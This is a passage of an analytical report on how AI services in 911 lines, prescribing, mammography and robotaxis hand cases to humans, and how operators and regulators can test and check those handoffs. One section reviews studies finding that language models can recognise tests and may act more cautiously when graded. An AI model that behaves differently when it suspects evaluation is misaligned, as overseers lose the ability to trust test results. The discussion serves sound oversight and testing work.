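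Whether the AI is biased is also an open question. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that in 2019 a city technology officer warned the department about research showing that AI could worsen bias, and recommended that the department plan to share details with the public. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her concerns included accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. The warning is a good reason to check for bias, but it is not evidence that Corti's prompts treat some callers worse than others. The University of Washington is evaluating the program.

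On paper, Seattle fails to human more fully than the other call centres, because a dispatcher decides before the transfer and a nurse decides afterwards. But the prompts push the dispatcher only toward a slower response. The nurses in the Ohio State experiment also made their own decisions, and misleading predictions still made them less accurate.

Corti's earlier work shows why it matters whether AI steers calls toward an emergency response or away from one. In Danish research, its software detected cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers but raised more false alarms. Those false alarms send ambulances to people who don't need them. In Seattle, a false alarm means flagging a serious call as minor, which can harm the patient. An error rate that was tolerable for detecting cardiac arrest may therefore be too high for flagging minor calls. Sayre has said that the next step is to turn the AI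 on for more serious calls, where it could do more good by spotting emergencies that dispatchers miss, or more harm by suggesting further diversions.

We can't tell from the 32% increase which is happening. More transfers would be an improvement if dispatchers had been sending ambulances to people with minor complaints, but a warning if the extra callers included people who needed an ambulance quickly. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but that did not happen. This suggests dispatchers still use their own judgement, though it could also mean some of them pay little attention to the screen.

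### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A health service can also change its default as it gains experience. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how a physician's review loosens in stages. Each stage treats an AI mistake differently:

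| Patients | What the physician does | If the AI chooses badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription first | The physician can stop it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already be using the treatment |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | The physician may never see it |

All three stages involve a physician, so a company could describe any of them as human oversight. Only the first fails to human, because nothing reaches the patient until the physician approves it. From the 101st patient on, the machine acts first and the physician finds out later. If the physician is ill for a week, the 50th patient has to wait, but the 150th gets a prescription that nobody has checked.

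This is easier to defend for acne because L is small. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a patient whose skin becomes irritated can usually stop using the cream. The larger risk is probably a rash that isn't acne, because treating it as acne may delay the right diagnosis. Utah already allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal, unlike a first prescription, follows an earlier decision to prescribe.

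The thresholds are round numbers, and reaching them doesn't prove much about safety. If the physician found no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, and if there were none in the first 500, it could still be about 0.6%. If the patient count alone determines when review loosens, review could loosen even after the physician had corrected many prescriptions. A stricter design would also require a low number of corrections.

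Even when staff review fewer of the AI's cases, the AI should still refer every case it cannot handle to a doctor. A patient whose rash it cannot identify needs a doctor immediately, whether that patient is the first or the five-hundred-and-first. Reviewers checking a weekly sample can discover that the AI has not been referring such cases, but only after those patients have gone without a doctor.

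### Mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence for dividing work between people and a machine comes from breast screening, because researchers tested the whole arrangement in a randomized trial. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI first scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

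Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. That is about seven more for every 100 women with cancer, and using AI caused no more false alarms.

Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, as ecancer reported in January 2026. Standard screening needs two readings per woman. A 44% cut leaves 112 readings for every 100 women, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader.

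The score estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer, whereas the confidence signals that trigger deferral in other systems reflect how unsure the AI is. A scan that the AI confidently rates as high-risk therefore gets more human attention. The service saves labour by removing the second reader from low-scoring scans, but one radiologist still reads each of them, even when the AI is confident that the scan is clear. A cancer in one of these scans is missed only if both the AI and the radiologist underestimate it.

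Those two errors may be linked, because a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully. A laboratory test of the software alone would not show this effect. The trial compared what happened to women under each arrangement, so its results already include any loss of attention, and the AI arrangement still found more cancers.

To track mistakes, the trial also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, usually after the woman notices a symptom. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

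The result supports this particular arrangement more than AI screening in general. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sending some scans to two readers and how much from marking suspicious areas, or what would happen if the AI cleared low-scoring scans on its own. Radiologists' unaided skill might also fade over the years, as may have happened to the Polish doctors who used AI in bowel examinations.

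### Trigger, default and who bears the error

The five services differ less in whether they involve a person than in when they do and what that person can still change.

| Service | What brings the machine in | Default | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans 911 | All staff are busy and the call comes from near a known crash | The human queue, unless the caller says "yes" | Someone with a new emergency, if a caller says "yes" and hangs up |
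| Salt Lake County's non-emergency line | Someone calls the line | The AI, unless it detects an emergency | A caller whose emergency sounds routine |
| Seattle 911 | Any medical call | The dispatcher, whom the AI may prompt to use the nurse line | A patient who needed an ambulance sooner |
| Nolla Health, after 100 patients | A patient seeks acne treatment | The AI prescribes and a physician may review it later | The patient, at least until the review |
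| Swedish screening trial | Any scan | One radiologist, or two if the score is 10 | A woman whose cancer scores low and escapes the one reader |

In every row, the service saves staff time and a member of the public bears the harm from a mistake, so the operator tends to notice the benefit sooner than the harm. The Swedish trial corrected for this by following the women until their next screening. In Seattle, the record stops at the transfer, and a dispatcher who made the wrong choice may never find out.

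The New Orleans tool is the only one whose starting condition guarantees that the human fallback is busy. Even so, both it and the Swedish tool sensibly automate cases that need little human attention, so that people have more time for the rest. The benefit lasts only if the operator keeps those people. Fasold estimates that his agency is about 40% short of full staffing, and he says the AI saves two hours a day. If a city used that saving as a reason to leave posts empty, the rule would still send doubtful cases to a person, but those callers would wait longer.

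## How to test the direction of failure

An AI call agent that sends dispatchers too many routine calls causes queues and complaints, but a call it wrongly keeps looks like any other routine enquiry. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar problem in computer security, where a wrongly admitted user goes unnoticed. An operator testing whether a system fails to human therefore has plenty of evidence about needless deferrals but very little about calls the system should have deferred and didn't, which usually do more harm.

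### Why transfer counts are not enough

Operators tend to publish the number of calls their AI handed over. For example, FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports that an AI agent in Washington State went live on a county's non-emergency line on the day of a severe storm. The line received about 2,500 calls in 48 hours, and the agent transferred 149 of them to dispatchers as possible emergencies. One caller's husband, who had a health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors.

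These transfers show that the agent can recognise some emergencies and that its connection to dispatchers works, but not how many emergencies it failed to transfer. Suppose the line received 100 emergency calls during the storm. An agent that transferred all 100 and 49 harmless calls would report 149 transfers, but so would an agent that transferred only 50 of the emergencies and 99 harmless calls.

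Success rates have the same problem. FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls* quotes officials in Florida as saying their agent had resolved 98.5% of non-emergency reports. If "resolved" means that the call ended without a dispatcher, the rate counts a missed emergency as a success.

Correcting only the visible mistakes, such as unnecessary transfers to a person, can make hidden ones more common. Motorola Solutions supplies an AI agent to the San Diego County Sheriff's Office. The company says the agent came to handle more calls without a person because its team repeatedly identified types of call that the agent was transferring unnecessarily, gave it procedures for handling them and checked the effect on live calls. That is sensible for questions about the jail, which are among the office's most common calls. But each round moves the system further toward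 automation, and nothing moves it back unless somebody searches just as hard for calls the agent should have transferred.

That search requires people to review a random sample of the calls the machine kept. A review of complaints finds only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a review of low-confidence calls misses errors the AI made with high confidence. Before they see the AI's summary, reviewers should also decide whether a person ought to have taken the call. FOX 9's *Anoka County AI* reports that dispatchers in Anoka County, Minnesota, check the AI's transcripts for accuracy. This is useful, but a transcript can record every word correctly and still leave out the slurred speech that suggests a stroke.

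A small sample can miss many emergencies. The Snohomish County agent transferred 149 calls. Suppose it kept all of the other 2,350 or so, and reviewers checked 300 of those and found no emergencies. The rest could still include about 20 emergencies. Even if all 149 transferred calls were real emergencies, the agent would then have missed more than a tenth of the total.

Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling more heavily from calls that mention symptoms or injuries, as long as every call could be selected and they correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the total. They can also compare the kept calls with ambulance records and with later 911 calls from the same numbers, though this comparison will miss callers who gave up or got a lift to hospital.

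### How many clean tests are enough

Because emergencies are rare on these lines, operators also need test cases. If an AI misses a share p of emergencies, its chance of catching all of n independent emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n when p is small. After 300 tests without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is under 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 test emergencies without a miss. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, apply the same rule to a target of one failure in a billion, which requires three billion runs without a failure.

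Suppose that 1 in 500 of the 35,000 calls CBS News reported for the AI call-taker in Lake County, Indiana, was a real emergency, for a total of 70. If the AI transferred all 70, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3/70, or about 4%, so it might still miss one emergency in 25. Collecting 30,000 emergencies at this rate would take 15 million calls. The calculation also assumes that someone has checked the calls the AI kept, because that is the only way to know there were exactly 70 emergencies.

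A single miss makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying learned controllers, gives the number of trials needed to show that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to a call line with a stricter target:

| Failures found | Trials to show a rate under 5%, with 90% confidence | Trials to show a rate under 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence |
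|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 77 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | 105 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | 132 | About 78,000 |

An AI that only just meets its target will probably fail the shortest test. Even an AI with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 calls. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a planning formula for a system that is about twice as good as it needs to be. For this target, it implies roughly 77,000 test calls.

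The operator has to choose the number of tests in advance. An operator who adds tests after every miss and stops when the result looks good will get a bound that is too low. Ray and Thakkar avoid this problem with a slightly wider bound that remains valid whenever testing stops.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as real ones. Thirty thousand rewordings of 100 scripts are closer to 100 independent tests than to 30,000. If strong accents are more common among real callers than test callers, the real miss rate may exceed the bound. *Probabilistic Modelling* notes that existing test cases often don't match real use and that collecting enough labelled ones usually takes a long time. Ray and Thakkar assume that the real mix is known exactly, which is seldom true of an emergency line.

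### What functional safety adds

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems dealt with hidden failures long before AI. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, classifies failures by whether they are dangerous and whether automatic checks detect them.

A valve on a tank may be designed to close when the pressure gets too high. If it closes for no reason, the plant stops and everyone notices, which is a safe failure. If it sticks open and a sensor reports the fault, staff can repair it before they need it. If it sticks open and no check detects the fault, this is a *dangerous undetected failure*, and the valve looks like a working one until the pressure rises.

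*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic checks detect. Engineers look for the rest with a periodic *proof test*, such as making the valve close. Suppose the valve develops a dangerous failure once in 50 years on average, and the checks detect 60% of these failures. That leaves 0.008 undetected failures a year. If engineers test the valve once a year and repair any fault they find, an undetected failure lasts six months on average. The valve is then unable to close 0.4% of the time, so it would fail in about one emergency in 250. Testing it every three months would cut this to one in 1,000.

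A missed deferral is like the stuck valve, and the share of an AI's errors that lead it to defer is like diagnostic coverage. In Sánchez's harder test, that share was 61% for Claude Fable 5 but only 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a confidence cutoff of 90.

Proof tests work well for the equipment around the model. A test call that always meets the transfer rule can confirm that a dispatcher's phone rings and that the caller's location appears on the screen. Phone lines and screens break over time, as valves do, so regular testing limits how long a fault can stay hidden.

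The model itself is harder to test in this way. A single test can check a valve's one job, but each caller brings the model a different problem. Valves also wear out, whereas a model's faults stay the same unless the model is changed. IEC 61508 calls faults built into a design *systematic*. For software, it relies mainly on rules for developing and checking the code, because a yearly failure rate poorly describes a bug that appears whenever a particular input arrives. Those checks are less useful for a learned model, because its decision rules come from training and nobody can inspect them line by line.

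### Methods for testing the software

Engineers can break part of a system on purpose and see whether the case goes to a human or stays with the automation. They might disconnect the network, freeze a camera image or delete a confidence score. These *injected faults* are the most direct test of what a system does when part of it is broken. Deleting the confidence score, for example, would reveal a program that acts on an answer without one. However, engineers can inject only the faults they think of, so a car that stops correctly when its camera fails may still misread a clear picture.

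Testers can check how the system handles doubtful cases by having actors or synthetic voices call with scripted emergencies, including some that sound routine, such as an arm that has felt heavy since breakfast. Anoka County offers a public demo line, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Anoka County Launches AI Pilot to Screen Non-Emergency Calls*, so outsiders might be able to run this test without tying up the real line. The results would apply to the real line only if both lines use the same software and settings.

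At 30 seconds each, 30,000 test calls on the real line would take up 250 hours of dispatchers' time. Sending the calls to a separate desk would avoid this, but the test would no longer show whether busy dispatchers answer. The scripts also contain only emergencies their writers know about, and the AI's developers probably thought of the same ones.

In *shadow mode*, the AI listens to calls that people are handling and records what it would have done. The callers are real, but nobody depends on the AI's decision. Reviewers can compare that decision with the dispatcher's, though they need to investigate disagreements instead of assuming the dispatcher was right. The main limit is that the AI can't ask its own questions. A caller who mentions chest pain to a dispatcher might not mention it to a machine, and shadow mode can't detect that.

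Simulation can produce as many rare cases as an operator wants, including combinations that would be dangerous to stage, such as a power cut during a flood. *Science of Safe AI* warns that simulation and testing offer no formal guarantees, lack good measures of coverage and may have little relevance to real conditions. For example, a simulated caller who describes his symptoms in full sentences is easier for the system to handle than a real caller who is frightened and struggling to breathe.

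A formal proof can guarantee that a program behaves correctly for every input, but *Science of Safe AI* notes that this becomes very difficult for large systems and for properties that depend on meaning. No formula defines whether a caller needs an ambulance. The switching logic around a model is much simpler. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, a document on the US government site 911.gov, describes a workflow that Arlington County built for storms. The software asks why the person is calling and compares the answer with a list of phrases. If it finds a match, it asks whether the call is about the storm, and if the caller says no, it transfers them to a person.

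An engineer could try to prove that only a match followed by a "yes" keeps a caller from reaching a person. The attempt would expose any case in which nobody had specified where the call should go, such as when the caller stays silent. It would not show that the software can tell a "yes" from a cough.

A proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a monitoring program in which more than 99% of inputs follow a path that always returns the correct result. Automated reasoning can prove this in one step, so testers can focus on the remaining 0.57% of inputs, where each test is worth 176 random ones.

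Suppose a fixed rule covers 90% of emergencies on a call line, and engineers can prove that it always transfers them. To keep the overall miss rate under 1 in 10,000, the AI must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the other emergencies. Showing this takes 3,000 tests without a miss instead of 30,000, provided they all use emergencies the rule doesn't cover. Ray and Thakkar's tool handles programs that process whole numbers, not learned models, so the proof would cover only the rule, and the model would still need the tests.

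### Whether the model recognises a test

Most of these methods assume that an AI treats a test case like a real one, but language models can often tell the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores show whether models can recognise tests, not whether they notice unprompted or act differently when they do.

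The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when tested. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 smaller open models a set of harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% on average, but with only 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response. A test could therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be in service. But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real, so mentioning a grader may lower compliance simply by making the request seem more serious. Only 21 of the 140 wording effects were statistically significant.

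Nayan and colleagues also found that some models were recognising tests by their format rather than their purpose. When real requests were formatted like benchmark questions, several of the better detectors did no better than chance.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

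Developers can count how often a model's output mentions being in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate between safety tests and real use for the language model Beam. The rates were similar, except in tests of prompts designed to bypass Beam's safeguards. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This seems right, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones.

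These experiments did not measure whether a model transfers more callers when a call looks like a test, so the size of the problem for emergency lines is unknown. Operators can reduce the risk by placing test calls from ordinary phone numbers, at ordinary times and with ordinary background noise. Thirty simulated heart attacks in a row from one number would be easy to recognize as a test. Operators can avoid the problem by reviewing a random sample of the calls the AI kept, because those callers are real.

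### Drills with the AI turned off

Even if an AI hands over every doubtful case, the service can still fail if the people who receive those cases can't deal with them. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about financial firms, Shelby (2026) argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A human fallback needs enough staff who can do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls the fallback fictional if a firm has closed the manual process that its plan depends on.

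One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions while a staffed contact centre remains available. The plan stops being sound if the firm shrinks the contact centre because the assistant is doing well, even though the written plan would stay the same.

Turning the AI off for a while shows whether the fallback plan still works. Salt Lake County's non-emergency line gets about 1,150 routine questions a day, according to the county. If each took a dispatcher three minutes, losing the AI agent would add about 58 hours of work a day, or roughly seven eight-hour shifts. Dispatchers did this work before the agent arrived and could probably do it again in the first few months, but after several years of leaving posts empty, there might be too few of them.

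A drill should measure how long callers wait and how many mistakes staff make, and compare both with normal service. A drill at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, with managers standing by, reveals little about how staff would cope with a storm on a Friday evening, but turning off the AI during a real storm could harm callers. An operator could start with simulated calls, then move to quiet live hours and later to busier ones. Spare staff would step in only if waits passed a set limit, which would show that there are too few regular staff to cover for the AI.

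### Why the evidence expires

A test result applies to the particular software version, mix of callers and group of staff in the test. For example, clean driving records from before Waymo's August 2025 software update could not have revealed the school bus fault that appeared after it.

Companies that use another firm's language model have less control because, as Shelby points out, the model's version may change without notice. A short set of daily tests helps detect such changes, but only large ones. If an update raised the miss rate to 1%, a set of 300 test emergencies would have a 95% chance of catching at least one miss, but if the rate rose to only 0.1%, the chance would be 26%.

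An AI service can become less accurate when its callers change, even if the software stays the same. Shelby's example is a lender whose credit model still scores every application on time but becomes less accurate as the firm takes on a new group of customers. Shelby recommends monitoring the inputs and the accuracy of the results, and deciding in advance how inaccurate a model can become before the firm treats it as failed.

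Staff change too. If 30% of dispatchers leave each year, only about half of those who took part in a drill will still be there two years later. Their replacements may be just as good, but the drill did not test them.

Replacing the model invalidates only some of the evidence. A proof about the switching logic holds until somebody changes the logic, and a new model doesn't affect whether a dispatcher's phone rings. But the new model needs new tests, because the old model's 30,000 clean results are evidence only about the old model.

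Operators also need to decide what happens in the meantime. Dai and colleagues would give a system more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action agreed in advance and a clearly assigned person to escalate to. On a call line, the signal could be the number of missed emergencies found in a monthly review of randomly chosen calls. If that number rises above a set level, the head of dispatch could have the AI transfer every caller who mentions a symptom. The same rule could apply automatically after each update, so that the new model fails to human until somebody has tested it.

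## What regulators and the public can check

An operator can test its own service by reviewing the calls its AI handled itself, breaking parts on purpose or turning the AI off for a night. Outsiders can do very little of this, because the operator controls the recordings, the logs and the off switch. They have to rely on what the operator must report by law, what it volunteers and what people happen to see.

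California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, used to rely heavily on what people happened to see. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, the DMV learned that cars were stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports.

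### Rules that require a person

Some laws address human control in general terms. The European Union's AI Act has an article on human oversight and another on robustness that covers fail-safe plans. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to a human decision in some cases.

A company might meet a general rule of this kind by putting somebody in front of a screen. Suppose a hospital has a doctor approve every decision its AI makes. If she gets 400 in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. An inspector who counts signatures will find that a human approved everything. The doctor may also have lost the skill to do the work without the AI, or have no authority to overrule it. The rule could make matters worse, because she would take the blame for errors she had no time to find.

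A law can specify what the person who answers a request must be able to do, and California now does this for requests from emergency officials. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records that the state's emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies that run driverless cars must have a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and the company must have remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs.

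These provisions cover time, knowledge and authority. A dispatcher can check the response time with a stopwatch, and the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout would clearly break the new 30-second limit. The rules still need to start by requiring a person, since otherwise there is nobody to train or give authority to. But the limit covers only calls from officials to the company, not the time a car spends blocking a junction while it waits for remote staff to answer a question it has sent them.

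Skill and tiredness are harder to regulate. California requires remote assistants to have training and a valid driver's licence, though the DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign licence counts. Shift lengths vary widely between companies. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, work shifts of under eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

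### What California requires companies to show

The DMV finished a major revision of its rules on 28 April 2026. A company that wants a permit must now submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. The federal government has only encouraged companies to submit safety assessments, and it doesn't approve or comment on them.

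California also requires companies to state in writing which way their cars fail. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the legal text for cars in commercial service, a company must describe what its cars do if the link to remote staff fails or gets worse. It must also describe how they react outside the conditions they were designed for, and how they come to a controlled stop after a system failure. This includes moving a safe distance from active traffic lanes, as far as practicable. Someone at the company must sign these documents under penalty of perjury.

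This gives the regulator a clear claim to check, but not everything needed to check it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that a company has to show how its evidence supports the safety case, but doesn't have to submit all the evidence, which may be highly technical and very long. If a company says its cars pull over but some of them would stop in a junction, the DMV may not find out until one does.

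The new reports should help it find out. Companies must report each *immobilization*, including how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked emergency vehicles, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at the same time. But a stop counts only if the car was in an active traffic lane and someone then had to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely.

Under that definition, Waymo would have had to report at most about 4% of the long stops during the San Francisco blackout, because nearly all of them ended when the car drove on by itself. A car that waited 20 minutes for a remote agent's answer and then drove away would not appear in the reports, even if it had blocked an ambulance the whole time.

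California has also stopped requiring companies that test automated cars to report every *disengagement*, when someone switches off the automated mode because of a failure or a safety concern. The DMV ended this requirement because the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and, in its view, gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report only the cases where a test driver took over because the system had failed.

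The DMV has a point, because a company whose test drivers took over at the first sign of doubt would have looked worse than one whose drivers took chances. But disengagements were the nearest thing in the state's reports to a deferral rate, even though they covered only cars in testing. The DMV's reason for dropping them also applies to any deferral rate that a company publishes without other measures. Such a rate makes a company look better for deferring less, even if its machine is keeping cases that it should pass on.

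Besides suspending or revoking a permit, the DMV can now respond to what it learns by cutting the size of a fleet, limiting where or when the cars run, or requiring a person on board. Police officers can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has to forward the notice to the DMV, but the police don't have to send a copy, and the law sets no penalty.

The rules may not survive in their present form. According to Inside Global Tech, the California Teamsters union has promised to sue, and some requirements, such as the two-way voice link for emergency officials, may conflict with federal authority over car design.

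### Markey's questions to seven companies

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often their remote staff help the cars and how often that help changes what a car does. None of the companies gave a figure.

Motional came closest, telling Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. It credits better software for the drop. That is plausible, but the percentages don't show the total number of interactions, and the share would also fall if the cars had started requesting help with many other things.

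The companies were more open about transmission delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds for signals from Motional's cars to its staff. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Each company decides for itself how much delay is safe.

Markey asked how long it takes, on average and at worst, for a human to begin dealing with a car's request. The companies that gave figures mostly reported how long a signal takes to travel. Waymo added that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but it gave no worst case. Transmission times don't show how long cars wait for a free agent. In the blackout, signals could have travelled at their usual speed while cars waited minutes.

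All seven companies also assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office doubts these assurances because the Waymo car in Austin acted on a remote agent's wrong answer about a school bus.

One incident can't show how often the protection fails, but it suggests that the protection is weaker when the car can't check an agent's answer with its own sensors. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can reject the path because its sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, the car had asked about something its sensors could not settle, so it was poorly placed to detect a wrong answer.

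Outsiders could judge the assurance if companies published how often their cars reject advice and how often the cars follow wrong advice. The companies should be able to calculate both rates. Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software, May Mobility adds every staff suggestion to the vehicle's log, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Waymo logs every interaction and measures whether its agents' answers are correct.

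### The companies' case for confidentiality

May Mobility told Markey that its rate of remote sessions changes constantly as the technology improves, and that comparisons could mislead because companies have no standard way to count sessions. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent replies. It also called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. Nuro warned that a detailed public answer could expose security weaknesses.

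The objection about counting is a good one. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests, the cars resolve 900 of them before an agent answers, agents answer the other 100, and 20 of those answers change what a car does. The company could truthfully report 1,000, 100 or 20. This problem can be met by agreeing on definitions and publishing all three numbers.

The strength of the trade-secret objection depends on how detailed the figures are. A breakdown by city and hour might show rivals where Waymo's software performs poorly. They would learn much less from a national total published three months late. Companies could give the details to a regulator in confidence. Several offered Markey's office further discussions, and Aurora specifically offered a briefing that would protect its proprietary information. That could satisfy the senator, but the public would still have to rely on his account.

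In 2025, Waymo also let the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide. So a company can open its operation to inspection without publishing its secrets. However, the audit took place before the blackout and, by Waymo's account, covered training and working practices but not how often agents give wrong answers.

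The companies' strongest argument is their overall safety. Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That record reflects the whole arrangement, including the times the software asked for help and the times it should have asked but didn't. Passengers may reasonably care more about the crash rate than about how often the software asks for help.

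But a crash rate leaves out the harm that cars do by standing still, such as when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance. The rate is also an average dominated by ordinary days. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, one day's driving by the whole fleet is about half a percent of the record's 127 million miles. So although the record is good evidence about everyday driving, it is weak evidence about what happens when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once.

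### Proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake

At San Francisco's March 2026 hearing on the blackout, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, SFCTA reports. It also would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would be able to respond faster.

The second refusal is odd, because two weeks earlier Waymo gave Markey its worldwide numbers of agents and cars. The same letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information too confidential to share. Perhaps Waymo wanted to protect the figures for particular cities or hours. The supervisors would need those figures, since a worldwide average doesn't show how many agents were free to help in San Francisco at 5 p.m. on the day of the blackout.

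Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, told Reuters that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators would be derelict if they did not respond by "requiring some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly" (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

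An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout. It could cut the power and the mobile network and fill the streets with rubble, so cars might need help from remote staff just as they lost contact with them. No test could prove that a fleet would cope, but a company could simulate its whole fleet with the traffic lights and the network down, then repeat part of the exercise with empty cars on closed streets. Publishing how many cars stopped in a traffic lane, and for how long, would give outsiders better evidence than the company's assurances.

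Koopman and Cummings both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense because a fault that every car shares does more damage in a larger fleet. California requires companies to get a permit change approved before making any of seven kinds of change, such as adding a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but enlarging the fleet is not one of them.

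### Bills that would require more

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff. In a 31 March press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also promised a bill with standards for transmission delay, the location and qualifications of remote staff, and reporting.

An earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, may be more useful for checking how cars fail. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it in the House in July 2025, and Markey introduced it in the Senate the following January, before his inquiry began. The bill would make companies report unplanned stoppages and miles travelled, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Anyone could then calculate how often a company's cars stop when they shouldn't. If the definition of a stoppage included cars that later drove away by themselves, the bill would also close the gap in California's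 reports.

Mullin proposed another bill in July 2026, after Waymo cars jammed San Francisco's streets on the Fourth of July. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act is meant to set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that the city's mayor, who had earlier welcomed Waymo to a car-free street, joined Mullin to present the bill.

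Washington, D.C., is considering a revised bill that would let the city set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles and limit the operators' hours, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). An inspector could easily check the ratio, but it is a crude measure. One operator for every 40 cars may be plenty if each car needs help once a day, but far too few if each needs it every ten minutes. A limit on how long cars wait for help would be closer to what the city wants.

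### Promises from developers

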